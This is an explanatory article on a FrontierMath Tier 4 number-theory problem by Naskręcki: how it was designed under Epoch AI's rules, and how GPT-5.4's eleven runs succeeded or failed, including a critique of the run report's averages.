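The traces add up to zero, as they did for p = 5, where they were 2 and −2. To see why this always happens, let d be a number that is not a square modulo p, and replace a by d²a and b by d³b. The value of the new cubic at dx is d³ times the value of the old one at x. Since d³ is not a square either, multiplying by it swaps nonzero squares and non-squares. So where the old curve has two points at x, the new one has none at dx, and vice versa. A root gives one point on each curve. Including the points at infinity, the two curves have 2p + 2 points in total, so their traces are opposite.

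The new cubic also satisfies the constraint, because its roots dr, ds and du are still distinct. The replacement is invertible, so applying it to every curve in the family gives the same family with the sign of every trace reversed. The sum of the traces therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. Modulo 7, one can take d = 6, which leaves a unchanged and reverses the sign of b. This swaps the last two curves in the table and maps each of the others to itself, so the traces of those other curves are zero.

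Once the traces have cancelled, each curve counts as p + 1 points, and the total is simply p + 1 times the number of curves:

(p + 1)(p − 1)(p − 2)/6

This is 12 for p = 5, 40 for p = 7 and 168,300 for p = 101. For p = 1,000,003, a direct search would have to test a million values of x for each of about 167 billion curves, while the formula immediately gives 166,667,833,335,666,668.

The traces cancel, but they are only one component of the answer. For p = 101, each of the 1,650 curves still contributes 102 points. The total would be zero only if no curve satisfied the constraint. Someone who notices the cancellation might wrongly answer zero, which is much like the mistake behind the two zero answers to Naskręcki's problem.

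The cancellation fails if the constraint also requires b to be a nonzero square. Modulo 7, only y² = x³ + 1 then satisfies the constraint, because its partner has b = 6, which is not a square. The total is 12 points, whereas p + 1 times the number of curves is 8. In a problem with complicated constraints, checking that the symmetry preserves them could be a substantial part of the work.

The toy problem illustrates the counting in S5, the constraint in S6 and the cancellation in S7. It cannot illustrate S3 or S4, because its curves are given as elliptic curves, so there is no hidden class to recognise, and it uses the traces of those curves themselves, so there are no auxiliary objects to derive.

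The cancellation could also be harder to arrange for other objects. The count for Naskręcki's 2017 surfaces contains a², which stays the same when the sign of a changes, so reversing traces would cancel nothing. The traces would still cancel for products of curves. If each object in the toy problem were a pair of the allowed curves, chosen independently, its point count would be the product of the two curves' counts, and the total for p = 101 would be 168,300² = 28,324,890,000.

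## How was it built, and why did he expect experts to need a month?

In the summer of 2025, Naskręcki told the Polish Press Agency that the problem was "essentially my buried scientific work". Science in Poland reported that he had put into it everything he had learned in his years of study and research.

Only Garry's List gives a detailed history, and it dates the unpublished paper to around 2018. By that account, Naskręcki then made the paper's result harder for the benchmark by adding deliberate stumbling blocks, and he tested the new version on o4-mini-high to make sure that current models could not solve it.

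His public posts don't appear to confirm this, but two of the details are consistent with better sources. An unpublished paper would explain the word "buried", and other Tier 4 authors were testing their drafts on o4-mini that spring. The stumbling blocks have no such support, and Garry's List does not describe them.

Naskręcki had a proved result but still had to turn it into an exam question. Mathematicians normally publish a statement with its proof, which other mathematicians read and judge. Epoch AI wanted a question with a single answer that a computer could mark, so he needed a number that a solver could reach only by understanding the mathematics.

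### The rules for Tier 4 authors

Epoch AI began looking for authors early in 2025. Aravind Asok (2025) recounts in *Mathematicians interact with AI, July 2025 update* that the organisation offered money for suitable problems, but many mathematicians had never heard of it and did not find the offer credible. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* puts the reward at $7,500 for each problem that o4-mini could not solve.

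Asok, a mathematician, lists the criteria that authors received. The answer had to be definite and checkable by computer, such as a large whole number. It had to be "guessproof", meaning that a solver had no realistic chance of finding it by luck or simple brute force. If finding the answer took heavy computation, the author had to supply programs that together ran in under an hour on standard hardware. Naskręcki mentioned a further instruction to design a completely new problem with no solution online.

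Automatic checking lets Epoch AI test many models, several times each, without asking an expert to read every attempt. But it excludes much of mathematics, because a proof that something exists, or that it cannot exist, often leaves no number to check. According to Asok, one geometer at the Berkeley meeting found it quite difficult to construct interesting problems under these constraints.

A large answer is hard to guess by luck. If the answer were a single digit, a model guessing at random would have about a 69% chance of getting it right at least once in eleven runs. With a 12-digit answer, the chance drops to about one in 80 billion. Educated guesses are a bigger risk, because a model can compute small cases and continue the pattern. In the point-counting sample over the field with 5¹⁸ elements, continuing the obvious pattern gives a number within 0.0004% of the correct answer. That number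 is still marked wrong, because the marking program accepts only the exact value.

The ban on published solutions serves the same purpose as keeping the questions secret. A new question can still rest on an old theorem, and Asok reports that models searched the web and picked out related papers. Basing a question on an unpublished result prevents models from looking it up, unless someone else has published something equivalent, as with the 2011 preprint that GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found.

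The one-hour limit on computing time ensures that someone who understands the mathematics can get the answer. It also restricted Naskręcki, since any programs in his own solution had to meet it. His question seems to involve a value too large to compute directly, but the cancellation in the last of his seven steps may allow the programs to finish in time.

### How a theorem becomes a number

A public sample problem on Epoch AI's site shows how an author can meet these rules. It has the same format as a Tier 4 problem, though it isn't one, and Epoch AI lists Galois theory among its subjects. The solver must find a degree-19 polynomial p(x) for which the curve p(x) = p(y) breaks into at least three pieces, not all straight lines.

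Every such curve contains the line x = y, because equal inputs give equal outputs. For most polynomials the rest of the curve is a single piece. For p(x) = x¹⁹ the whole curve splits into lines over the complex numbers, but the question excludes that case. The published solution uses a theorem about permutations by the English mathematician William Burnside to show that the only other possibility is a version of the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 19, named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev. Its curve consists of the line x = y and nine ellipses.

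This is a theorem, and infinitely many polynomials satisfy it, since shifting or stretching a Chebyshev polynomial doesn't change how the curve breaks up. Naskręcki therefore adds conditions that only one of them meets. The polynomial must have real coefficients and contain only odd powers of x, with x¹⁹ as the first term and −19x as the last. The problem is to find its value at x = 19.

That value is easy to calculate for anyone who has found the polynomial. One starts with 2 and 19, and gets each further number by multiplying the latest one by 19 and subtracting the one before it. The list begins 2, 19, 359, 6,802, and its twentieth entry is the answer:

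1,876,572,071,974,094,803,391,179

Nobody would guess these 25 digits, and a computer can check them instantly. But a correct answer doesn't show that the solver can prove the theorem. Someone who remembers that Chebyshev polynomials behave this way can write down the right one and compute its value without ruling out any alternatives.

### Two days in Berkeley

The mathematicians who met to finish Tier 4 found similar weaknesses in their own drafts. Epoch AI held the meeting in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025. About 30 people attended and worked in groups of six. According to Asok, the groups' fields were number theory, analysis, algebraic geometry, combinatorics, and topology and geometry. Naskręcki was one of five mathematicians from Europe on the project, according to Research in Poland (2025).

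Scientific American described the meeting as clandestine, which Asok disputes. Attendance was by invitation, and the nondisclosure agreement covered only the problems. The authors discussed the problems on the messaging app Signal because they feared a language model might scan ordinary e-mail and learn from it.

Epoch AI's announcement of the meeting, *2025 FrontierMath Symposium*, names a judge for each field. Ken Ono of the University of Virginia judged number theory, and Ravi Vakil of Stanford judged algebraic geometry. Naskręcki's problem combines these two fields. Garry's List says Naskręcki co-authored problems with both men, but that is probably a misreading, since Research in Poland says only that he was "working alongside" them.

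Epoch AI expected participants to strengthen their drafts with colleagues from neighbouring areas. Participants spent most of the first day testing the drafts on AI models. Ono gave o4-mini a question he considered good enough for a doctoral student and watched it produce a correct solution in about ten minutes. The model spent the first two minutes on the literature, then practised on a simpler version of the question. Ono told Scientific American that this was "frightening".

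Asok's account is more sober. When a model gave a correct answer, its written reasoning sometimes showed it had solved a much simpler related problem that happened to have the same answer. He writes that such a solution would fail in an exam. He adds that stories of solved problems spread between the groups, creating an echo effect that may have made the models seem stronger than they were.

The participants also learned which kinds of problems were hard for the models. In well-studied areas, a model could often identify a suitable known result and apply it. In some areas of combinatorics, the models failed to solve problems that needed several steps and some ingenuity, even when the mathematicians supplied the relevant literature or the correct first steps. In algebraic geometry, restating a problem about shapes as algebra could change how a model responded, although human specialists switch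 between the two fairly easily. Naskręcki describes his problem as a long chain of steps based on unpublished work, which was a sensible design on this evidence.

The group discarded many drafts. According to Polskie Radio, it rejected proposals when a model found the right track too quickly. The authors also had to consider future models, and Asok describes a pervasive fear that any problem a model seemed close to solving would soon be solved. By the end of the weekend they had found ten questions that o4-mini could not solve. Neither Naskręcki nor Epoch AI has disclosed whether his problem was one of them, or how much he changed it in Berkeley.

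The judges were to give an award for the best problem, based partly on how long they expected it to remain unsolved by AI. Naskręcki's went unsolved for about ten months. Epoch AI's figures imply that AI systems had solved 18 of the 48 private problems before the GPT-5.4 tests, and that 28 were still unsolved afterwards. By this measure his problem was about average in difficulty for Tier 4, though some of the 28 may have remained unsolved only because they contained errors.

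### The estimate of a month

Naskręcki estimated that even a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to devise an approach to a Tier 4 problem. His estimate was for Tier 4 problems in general, and he did not say how long a complete solution to his own would take. Press reports that "top mathematicians" would need a month overstate his claim.

Both English reports of the interview paraphrase the estimate, but Science in Poland has a "PhD-level mathematician" and Polskie Radio has a "PhD-level specialist". The difference matters because a month is a bold claim about a specialist in the right field but seems modest for a mathematician from a distant field, who would first have to learn the subject.

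He did not explain how he arrived at a month, but his other remarks suggest that he expected experts to spend some of it rediscovering the central result. If that result is unpublished, a solver cannot look it up. How long it takes to rediscover depends on how far it is from published work, which outsiders cannot judge. Some unpublished theorems follow from known ones by a short argument that nobody else had a reason to make.

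Someone attempting a Tier 4 problem also knows from the start that it can be solved and that the answer can be computed on an ordinary computer. Naskręcki presumably lacked this advantage when he first worked on the result. Asok points out that knowing a problem can be solved may be "game-changing". The 15 or 20 years Naskręcki had spent building his knowledge are therefore poor evidence that an expert would need a month. In that time he had to learn a field and find out which of its questions have good answers, whereas a solver starts with a well-chosen question.

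Experts might also need time to learn unfamiliar mathematics, but top specialists in arithmetic geometry, the field of Naskręcki's problem, would need little. He evidently believed that such specialists existed, because he later praised GPT-5.4 for understanding his idea "on par with the top experts in the field". He doubted that anyone in the world could solve all 50 problems, but together they range from topology to analysis, and a single problem covers much less ground.

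The argument is also long. Naskręcki's solution has seven steps, and the benchmark gives no credit for getting only six right. If a solver had an 80% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, the chance of getting all seven right would be about 21%. At 90% per step, it would be about 48%.

This is a good reason to expect wrong answers, but a weaker reason to expect that finding an approach would take a month. A solver can have a sound plan before working out the last steps. Someone who spends weeks on a problem can also go back, test small cases and fix mistakes. The official solution also may not be the shortest.

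The best test of the estimate would be a timed attempt by a specialist who had not seen the solution, but nobody appears to have published one for this problem. Epoch AI's own estimates of solving time vary widely. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says a researcher in the relevant branch would need multiple hours for a typical problem and multiple days for the hardest, but those figures seem to describe FrontierMath as a whole, most of which is easier than Tier 4. Epoch AI wrote in a comment specifically on Tier 4 that the problems "can take experts weeks to solve".

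The second description is the fairer comparison, but it is still less demanding than Naskręcki's because it allows weeks for the whole solution, while he allows a month just to find an approach. His estimate is believable for a good mathematician from a neighbouring field. It may well be too long for a specialist in arithmetic geometry, but there isn't enough public evidence to decide.

### His forecasts of 2025

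In July, Naskręcki compared AI to a very advanced calculator and said it "does not understand deep mathematics". Research in Poland supported his view by reporting that o4-mini, the best model tested, solved 6.3% of all 350 FrontierMath problems. That figure is almost certainly for Tier 4 alone, since 3 out of 48 is 6.3%. Scientific American reported that o4-mini solved around 20% of the problems in the three easier tiers.

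Seven months later, he credited GPT-5.4 with an expert's understanding of his idea. He also admitted, in a post that Garry's List reproduces, that progress had far exceeded his expectations of the year before. Nauka w Polsce's *Karpacz/ Ekspert o rozwiązaniu problemu Naviera-Stokesa* (2026) reports that by September 2026 he was calling AI a tool that can solve the hardest mathematical problems imaginable.

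In August 2025, Naskręcki expected AI to saturate the benchmark, meaning answer most of its problems correctly, within two to three years. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 98% on Tier 4 after about 13 months. His forecast was too slow, but it was closer than those Research in Poland had reported from two better-known mathematicians. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, expected AI to need many years to solve the problems, and Igor Pak, the combinatorics judge in Berkeley, suggested that some might take up to 50.

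He may have been less sceptical than he sounded. In *Dr Naskręcki*, a September 2026 interview in Nauka w Polsce, he recalled betting colleagues a year earlier that the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, would be solved around July 2026. OpenAI announced a solution that September, and he considers the bet won.

His recollection is the only public evidence of the bet. If it is right, he made the bet at about the time he was telling reporters that AI "cannot create new concepts". The two would be consistent if he expected mathematicians to supply the ideas and AI to help work them out. He did call the solution a victory for people working together with machines.

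Naskręcki's best-known example of what AI could not do was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. "No current model will figure out how to prove the Riemann hypothesis," he said in 2025. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude. Four days later, in Nauka w Polsce's *Badacz o dowodzie na hipotezę Riemanna* (2026), Naskręcki confirmed that the proof had passed a full computer check and was correct.

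Taken literally, his prediction held, because he was speaking of the models of 2025 and the proof came from a later one. His reason for it now looks weaker. He had argued that AI was brilliant at combining existing knowledge but could not produce new concepts, yet he now expects models to make discoveries entirely on their own before long. It is harder to tell how many new concepts the proof contains and whether they came from Alpöge or Claude. Naskręcki wrote that reading the proof was like watching alien species of animals. He said that it arose from a complicated interaction with the model and that mathematicians still lack a deep understanding of its ideas.

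The same view of AI may have influenced how he designed his exam problem. An unpublished idea would be a serious obstacle for a model that could only combine published work. GPT-5.4 would have had to rediscover the idea or find a way around it using known mathematics.

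## How did GPT-5.4 reach the correct answer?

GPT-5.4 seems to have reached the answer partly through the steps of Naskręcki's own solution and partly through a shortcut. In the run report, Naskręcki credits the successful run with all seven of those steps. But according to Garry's List, he also said that the model did without the most advanced theory by using a pattern it had found and a summation trick. The run ended with a short program that produced the correct answer.

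GPT-5.4 reached the correct answer in one of the ten additional runs. Epoch AI, which had access to the model before its release, did these runs to measure its pass@10 score, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in ten tries. GPT-5.4 scored 38%, solving 18 of the 48 private problems.

Extra runs help only up to a point. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems on the three easier tiers in one run and 46% at least once in 32 runs, with each doubling of the number of runs adding less than the one before. GPT-5 then had another 100 runs at each of ten unsolved problems, picked at random, and solved none of them.

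No run could use the results of another, so the successful run would have had the same chance if it had come first. Garry's List describes ten failures followed by a success, and Naskręcki calls the successful run "run 11", but neither he nor Epoch AI gives the order of the runs, and some may have happened at the same time.

Naskręcki states explicitly in his description of the set-up that all eleven runs started from scratch, and there was no earlier success to copy from. Some wording in the run report suggests that the successful run had help. The report's conclusions describe the cancellation in S7 as something the model "fails to discover independently" and propose "access to prior successful attempts" as a possible remedy. This odd wording probably comes from the semi-automatic drafting.

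### The test conditions

According to Epoch AI's published instructions, models had one tool for working on the problem in March 2026, a Python interpreter. Each program could run for 30 seconds on ordinary hardware, and the model received only the program's printed output. The model had to split any longer calculation into pieces and, because the interpreter kept nothing between calls, copy results from one piece into the next.

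It came with several add-on libraries, including ones for finite fields, very large whole numbers and algebra. The list doesn't include a dedicated system for arithmetic geometry, such as Magma or SageMath, which can count the points on an elliptic curve with a single command. GPT-5.4 would have had to write routines like that itself.

The million-token limit covers what the model reads as well as what it writes. Epoch AI raised the limit from 100,000 tokens in November 2025 because models were increasingly running out. Each run at Naskręcki's problem used more than 100,000 tokens on reasoning alone, so the old limit would probably have ended the successful run before it reached an answer.

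The instructions also advise the model to plan, consider different approaches, summarise its findings from time to time and check its answer before submitting. The answer must be a Python function that takes no input, prints nothing and contains no comments.

### Did the model have the internet?

In the post introducing the run report, Naskręcki wrote that the model "has access to the internet, and can build tools". Epoch AI's instructions mention Python but not a search tool, and the second version of the benchmark uses the same instructions.

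GPT-5.4 may have been tested under different conditions from the published ones. In October 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only model in Epoch AI's collection of runs that could search the web, but Epoch AI was planning to experiment with search for others. It had also tested some models by hand in their ordinary web apps, with search allowed. According to *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, it did this with GPT-5.2 Pro in January 2026 after technical trouble with its usual set-up. However, Epoch AI disclosed the manual testing on those occasions, and its announcement about GPT-5.4 mentions none.

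GPT-5.4 Pro apparently found a 2011 preprint, which suggests that Pro, at least, could search, although the preprint might instead have been in its training data. Python could also have provided web access, because its standard library can fetch web pages if the machine has a network connection. The instructions do not specify whether it had one.

The simplest explanation is that Naskręcki was describing what such models can generally do. In the previous sentence, he wrote that the model "usually has no direct access to the literature", which would be a strange remark about a run with a search engine. If his central result is unpublished, a search could not have found it, but it could have found known theorems about the objects in the problem.

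### The course of the successful run

The run began like all the others. GPT-5.4 recognised an algebraic structure and computed a key quantity, then ran the brute-force tests and compared two ways of counting. These steps took the first 20 to 30% of the tokens in each run.

In the toy problem about cubics with three distinct roots, one could start similarly by noticing that the roots add up to zero, finding the totals for p = 5 and p = 7, and comparing the number of cubics with the number of ordered choices of roots.

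The runs diverged after this opening. Naskręcki distinguishes five strategies, and the successful run combined three of them. One of the five was to "use dimension arguments over the parameter space", which means drawing conclusions from the number of parameters that can vary freely. For example, K3 surfaces that contain r independent curves form families with at most 20 − r free parameters. Naskręcki's 2017 surfaces vary with one parameter, t, so a solver could conclude without studying the equation that a typical one contains at most 19 independent curves.

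At least 30% of the successful run's tokens went to developing an algorithm. If none of these tokens were also part of the opening, at most half of the tokens were left for planning and the theory in between.

According to Naskręcki's marks, only this run found three of the steps in full: recognising the special class (S3), the counting formula (S5) and the cancellation (S7). He wrote on X that only one run reached "a critical conclusion that enabled the entire solution", but did not say what the conclusion was. The cancellation is the best candidate, because it was the bottleneck according to the run report and almost no other run came close to finding it.

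According to the run report, GPT-5.4 got the number "via executable code—not analytic derivation". The rules require every answer to be a function, so even a guess formally counts as a program that returns a fixed number, but Naskręcki means that GPT-5.4's program carried out a calculation. The cancellation had apparently made the calculation small enough for a computer to finish in time, but the model still did not reduce it to a single formula.

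### The pattern and the summation trick

The only public description of the method comes from remarks that Garry's List attributes to Naskręcki without citing a source. He described a "very nice pattern" that connects the problem's arithmetic with its geometry, and "one very nice summation trick". According to the site, the trick let the model extrapolate a path to the solution and avoid the most advanced machinery. These remarks don't give enough detail to reconstruct what GPT-5.4 did, but the pattern and the trick both have simple counterparts in publicly available mathematics.

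The 2017 surfaces show how a solver can find this kind of pattern by experiment. The last column of the table is the number of points on a surface minus q² − 4q + 3, where q is the size of the field.

| q | t | Points on the surface | q² − 4q + 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 28 | 24 | 4 |
| 7 | 6 | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| 11 | 7 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Every difference is a perfect square, and the numbers being squared are the traces of an elliptic curve (−2, −2, 4 and 0 here). Someone with enough examples could guess the relation between the surface and the curve, then use it for a very large q. Naskręcki needed the theory of Shioda–Inose structures to prove the relation, but a solver can use it without knowing that theory.

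A classic summation trick is to add the terms in a different order. Suppose the task is to add up the squared traces of all curves y² = x³ + ax + b modulo an odd prime p, including the few whose cubic has a repeated root. One standard method for sums of this kind uses modular forms, a far more advanced theory than the trick requires.

For each curve, each value of x gets a score of 1 if it yields two points, 0 if it yields one, and −1 if it yields none. The scores for a curve add up to minus its trace. Squaring the trace therefore amounts to multiplying every score by every score, including itself, and adding up the products.

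Instead of finishing one curve before starting the next, one can fix two values of x and add up the product of their scores over all the curves. If the two values are different, the cubic takes every possible pair of results at them exactly once as a and b vary. Squares and non-squares are equally common among the nonzero numbers, so the products cancel. If the two values are the same, the product is 1 for every curve except those whose cubic is zero there, which leaves p(p − 1) curves. There are p values of x, so the total is

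p²(p − 1)

For p = 5 this gives 100, which agrees with a direct calculation over all 25 cubics. For p = 1,000,003 it gives 1,000,008,000,021,000,018, without the need to compute the trace of any individual curve.

Naskręcki could give GPT-5.4 full marks for recognising the "deep geometric structure" in S3 even if it avoided the heaviest theory, because his marks are for discovering a step and the run report does not require a proof. The model could have recognised the special class from its small cases, or from resemblance to known examples, and used the consequences without proving them.

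### Why the model doubted a correct answer

GPT-5.4 described its answer as "our best guess" and added, "I'm not fully confident." Such doubts appeared in every run, and Naskręcki lists four causes. Errors can build up over a long argument, and reasoning becomes compressed as the token budget runs down. Small cases sometimes behave unusually and cast doubt on a sound method. The model also had no way to check its result at the value in the question.

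The toy problem has an unusual small case of this kind. Its formula, (p + 1)(p − 1)(p − 2)/6, is correct for every prime from 5 upwards, but at p = 3 it gives 4/3, while the true number of points is 4. The formula fails there because its derivation excludes three values for the second root, and these are all equal modulo 3. A solver who tested p = 3 first might abandon a correct approach.

It is harder to understand why GPT-5.4 didn't do a final check. Naskręcki writes that the model "cannot execute its code for the target parameter value within the session". But the submitted function had to finish within 30 seconds when Epoch AI scored it, and the Python tool had the same time limit on similar hardware, so the model should have been able to run the function before submitting it.

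Naskręcki may have meant the brute-force code that the model used for small cases. In the toy problem with p = 1,000,003, a direct count at ten million values a second would take more than 500 years, while the formula is almost instant. GPT-5.4 could likewise have had a fast program that gave a number but no independent way to confirm it. This reading would make its doubt reasonable, although it isn't quite what he wrote.

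Alternatively, the model may have reached 660,000 tokens, when it was forced to submit, and had to submit a program it had not yet run. This could happen even in a run with little more than 100,000 tokens of reasoning if text counts again each time the model rereads it, which is unclear from the instructions. With 5,000 new tokens per turn, the running total would then pass 660,000 on the sixteenth turn, when the model had written only 80,000. The program might also have run close to the time limit, timing out in the session but finishing just in time on the scoring machine. The transcript would show which explanation is right, but it is not public.

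### "My personal move 37"

Naskręcki had no such doubts about the result. "It finally happened-my personal move 37 or more," he wrote on 5 March, in the post that NDTV embedded in its report. The Go program AlphaGo played move 37 in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised professional players, who went on to study it.

The comparison with move 37 is a little odd, because that move became famous for looking unlike anything a person would play, whereas Naskręcki praised this solution for feeling "almost human". He was probably comparing how shocking the two were. He wrote that he had felt the moment coming while testing new models in the preceding weeks, but still found it "eerie" to see an algorithm solve the task. He ended by writing that "my singularity has just happened", using a term for the point at which technological change becomes uncontrollable or unrecognisable.

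In *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, the commentator thezvi quoted the post as "very high praise". He was more restrained about the model as a whole, which he considered a substantial improvement on its predecessors but not a step change in core general abilities.

In a later, calmer post, Naskręcki called the solution "good mathematics written in a nice way", though he noted that someone would have to convert it into LaTeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics, to make it truly readable. Earlier, when GPT-5.2 solved Ken Ono's own Tier 4 problem, Ono reviewed the solution favourably overall but found its explanation somewhat lacking in rigour, according to Epoch AI. Naskręcki did not address rigour in his published comments.

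Garry's List reports that Naskręcki used GPT-5.4 the same day to test another idea he had been developing, and that it found a counterexample he thought would have taken him months to discover.

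## Why did the other ten runs fail?

Each of the ten failed runs left at least three of the seven official steps unfinished, and none found the full cancellation (S7). Five submitted a program that gave a wrong answer, three submitted a numerical guess, and two answered zero.

The table combines the run-by-run results that Naskręcki published. The six steps are finding a simpler structure (S1), computing an invariant (S2), recognising the special class (S3), producing the auxiliary objects (S4), producing the counting formula (S5), and determining what meets the constraints (S6). The last column applies his rule of one point for a step found in full and half a point for one found in part.

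| Run | Submission | Found in full | Found in part | Listed score | Score by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guess, 6.8% too high | none | S1–S3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | zero | none | S1, S2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | zero | S2 | S1, S3, S4, S6, S7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | wrong program | S1, S2 | S3–S6 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | wrong program | S1, S2 | S3–S6 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | wrong program | S2 | S1, S3–S6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
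| 7 | wrong program | S1, S2, S6 | S3–S5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 8 | guess, 6.5% too high | none | S1, S2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 9 | wrong program | S1, S2, S4, S6 | S3, S5 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 10 | guess, 6.4% too high | none | S1, S2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | correct program | S1–S7 | none | 7 | 7 |

All eleven runs found S1 and S2 at least in part. Eight made some progress on S3, while runs 2, 8 and 10 got no further than S2. Naskręcki calls this drop a phase transition between surface-level analysis and deep structural insight. But the later steps don't get steadily harder, since three runs found S6 in full and only one found S3 in full. Run 9 worked out the auxiliary objects and the constraints without fully recognising the special class, so the model could evidently take the steps out of order.

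### Five wrong programs

Runs 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9 missed the cancellation completely but found at least part of every other step. That omission alone could make a program score nothing because, like a direct count in the toy problem, the program might be correct in principle but run far beyond the 30-second limit.

All five runs also had only part of the counting formula, and a small mistake there is enough to give a wrong number. For example, forgetting the points at infinity in the toy problem gives 166,650 for p = 101 instead of 168,300. Naskręcki does not report what the five programs returned or whether any ran out of time.

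His summary gives 6.4% as the relative error of the closest wrong answer, the guess from run 10. If he included the programs in this comparison, all five gave less accurate answers than a guess from one of the weakest runs. This is quite possible, because one wrong term can put a program's answer far off, while a guess based on small cases tends to stay near the trend. But he may have compared only the guesses, since they are the only answers whose errors he lists.

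The problem might also have been flawed. According to 量子位, Epoch AI used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspicious problems before the June 2026 revision of the benchmark, then had mathematicians check them. If the mathematicians found this problem's wording ambiguous, some of the programs may have correctly answered a different question from the one intended.

### Three guesses with the same error

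Three runs computed small cases and extrapolated the pattern to the value in the question. These were presumably runs 1, 8 and 10, whose guesses were 6.8%, 6.5% and 6.4% too high. Naskręcki suspects a shared error, probably in estimating how many objects meet the constraints. The narrow spread supports this, since three unrelated errors would be unlikely to fall within 0.4 percentage points of each other. The fact that all three guesses were too high is much weaker evidence, because three independent errors would have the same sign a quarter of the time.

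A solver could easily make this kind of error in the toy problem. About one in six cubics has three distinct roots modulo p, so they might estimate that p²/6 curves qualify, when the exact number is (p − 1)(p − 2)/6. For p = 47, this makes the total 6.7% too high.

The error shrinks as p grows, to 3% for p = 101 and 0.0003% for p = 1,000,003. If the value in Naskręcki's question is very large, this kind of approximation would cause almost no error. An error of 6.5% would then suggest that the model's estimate was wrong by a roughly constant factor. For example, about one in sixteen of the objects it counted might not have met the constraints.

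The runs could not copy from each other, but they used the same model on the same question and probably computed many of the same small cases. Averaging the three guesses would not have helped, because their average is 6.6% too high.

Models have made similar mistakes on other Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that one author thought models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had needed a proof when he met the problem in his own research, and he thought a model that tried to prove the assumption might realise that the truth was more subtle.

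### Two answers of zero

Runs 2 and 3 answered zero because, according to Naskręcki, they wrongly inferred from one component vanishing that no parameters met the constraints. The same mistake is possible in the toy problem, where the traces cancel but the total is not zero.

Run 3 was the only failed run to find any of the cancellation, but it didn't have even a partial counting formula. Together, these may explain its answer, since the formula would show what is left after the cancellation. In the toy problem, this would be like discovering that the traces cancel without knowing that the number of points on each curve is p + 1 minus its trace.

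The explanation fits run 2 less well, because Naskręcki gave that run no credit for anything after S2. The run may have found some other quantity that vanishes.

Both runs had also tested small cases by brute force. If those totals were not zero, they should have been a warning, as the total of 12 for p = 5 would be in the toy problem. Perhaps the totals were zero, or perhaps the model treated the small cases as exceptions. It is unclear from Naskręcki's published account which happened.

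### Does writing code help?

Naskręcki sorts the model's approaches into five strategies. Seven runs tried to split the object into a product of simpler components. Analytic number theory, arguments from the number of free parameters, and classification of the auxiliary objects each appeared in five runs, and numerical extrapolation appeared in three. All but one run combined two or three strategies.

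He also estimates how each run divided its tokens between algebra, small-case experiments, geometric reasoning, developing algorithms, and planning or expressing doubt. The six runs that submitted a calculating program used 30 to 40% of their tokens on algorithms. The others used 25 to 30% on planning and doubt, and four of them used none on algorithms. He doesn't place run 3 with either the six or the four, so its share for algorithms was presumably between zero and 30%.

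Naskręcki concludes that writing code, even incorrect code, seems to force more rigorous reasoning about structure. Every run with a program scored higher than every run without one, except that the weakest run with a program, run 6, tied with the best run without one, run 3. If scores were unrelated to the type of submission, a split at least this clean would occur in only 2 of 462 equally likely arrangements, or about 0.4% of the time.

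Even this figure deserves some caution, because Naskręcki does not say how far he relied on Claude Code for the marks. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns researchers never to run statistical tests directly on marks from an AI judge, because such judges have systematic biases, such as favouring longer or more confident answers. Arawjo finds that the risk of a false finding remains even when the judge agrees closely with human markers, and that for many measures of agreement it is highest when agreement is almost perfect. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 samples.

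Even if the link is real, mathematical progress may lead to code rather than the other way round. The six runs that submitted a calculating program are exactly the six that found at least part of the counting formula. A run without a formula has little to program, so it may guess instead. Submitting code may also raise a run's marks, because a step is easier to recognise in a working program than in a page of tentative reasoning.

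The model chose its own method in all eleven runs, so their results cannot distinguish between these explanations. Epoch AI could test the claim by telling the model to start programming early in a randomly chosen set of runs and comparing their success rate with that of the rest.

### Errors in the run report

Some of the averages in the run report are wrong even if the listed scores are correct. The table compares the reported averages with averages calculated from those scores and from the stated marking rule.

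| Average score out of 7 | As published | From the listed scores | From the marking rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a calculating program | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| All other runs | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Guesses | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Zero answers | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| All eleven runs | 2.7 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The published average of 3.4 for the runs with programs leaves out the successful run, although Naskręcki lists it in that group. The average of 0.6 for the runs without programs leaves out run 3, the best of them. The average for the zero answers also seems to leave out run 3, since 0.5 is the score of run 2 alone. Naskręcki writes that the runs with programs scored 5.7 times as high as the others. The correct ratio is 4.0 with the listed scores and 2.9 with the marking rule, so he overstates the advantage, though it is still large.

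Naskręcki's own figures don't support his conclusion that "depth beats breadth". He says runs 2, 8 and 10 explored many strategies superficially, while runs 4, 5, 7 and 9 explored two or three in depth. But the runs he calls broad used an average of 1.7 strategies (he reports 1.3), fewer than the 2.8 used by the runs he calls deep. He also writes that runs 4, 7 and 9 each used at least three strategies, but his table lists only two for run 7.

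Across all eleven runs, the average listed score is 4.4 for those with three strategies and 1.8 for those with two. A run that is making progress may find more things to try, so this difference doesn't show that trying more strategies helps. Depth might still matter, but the number of strategies doesn't measure it.

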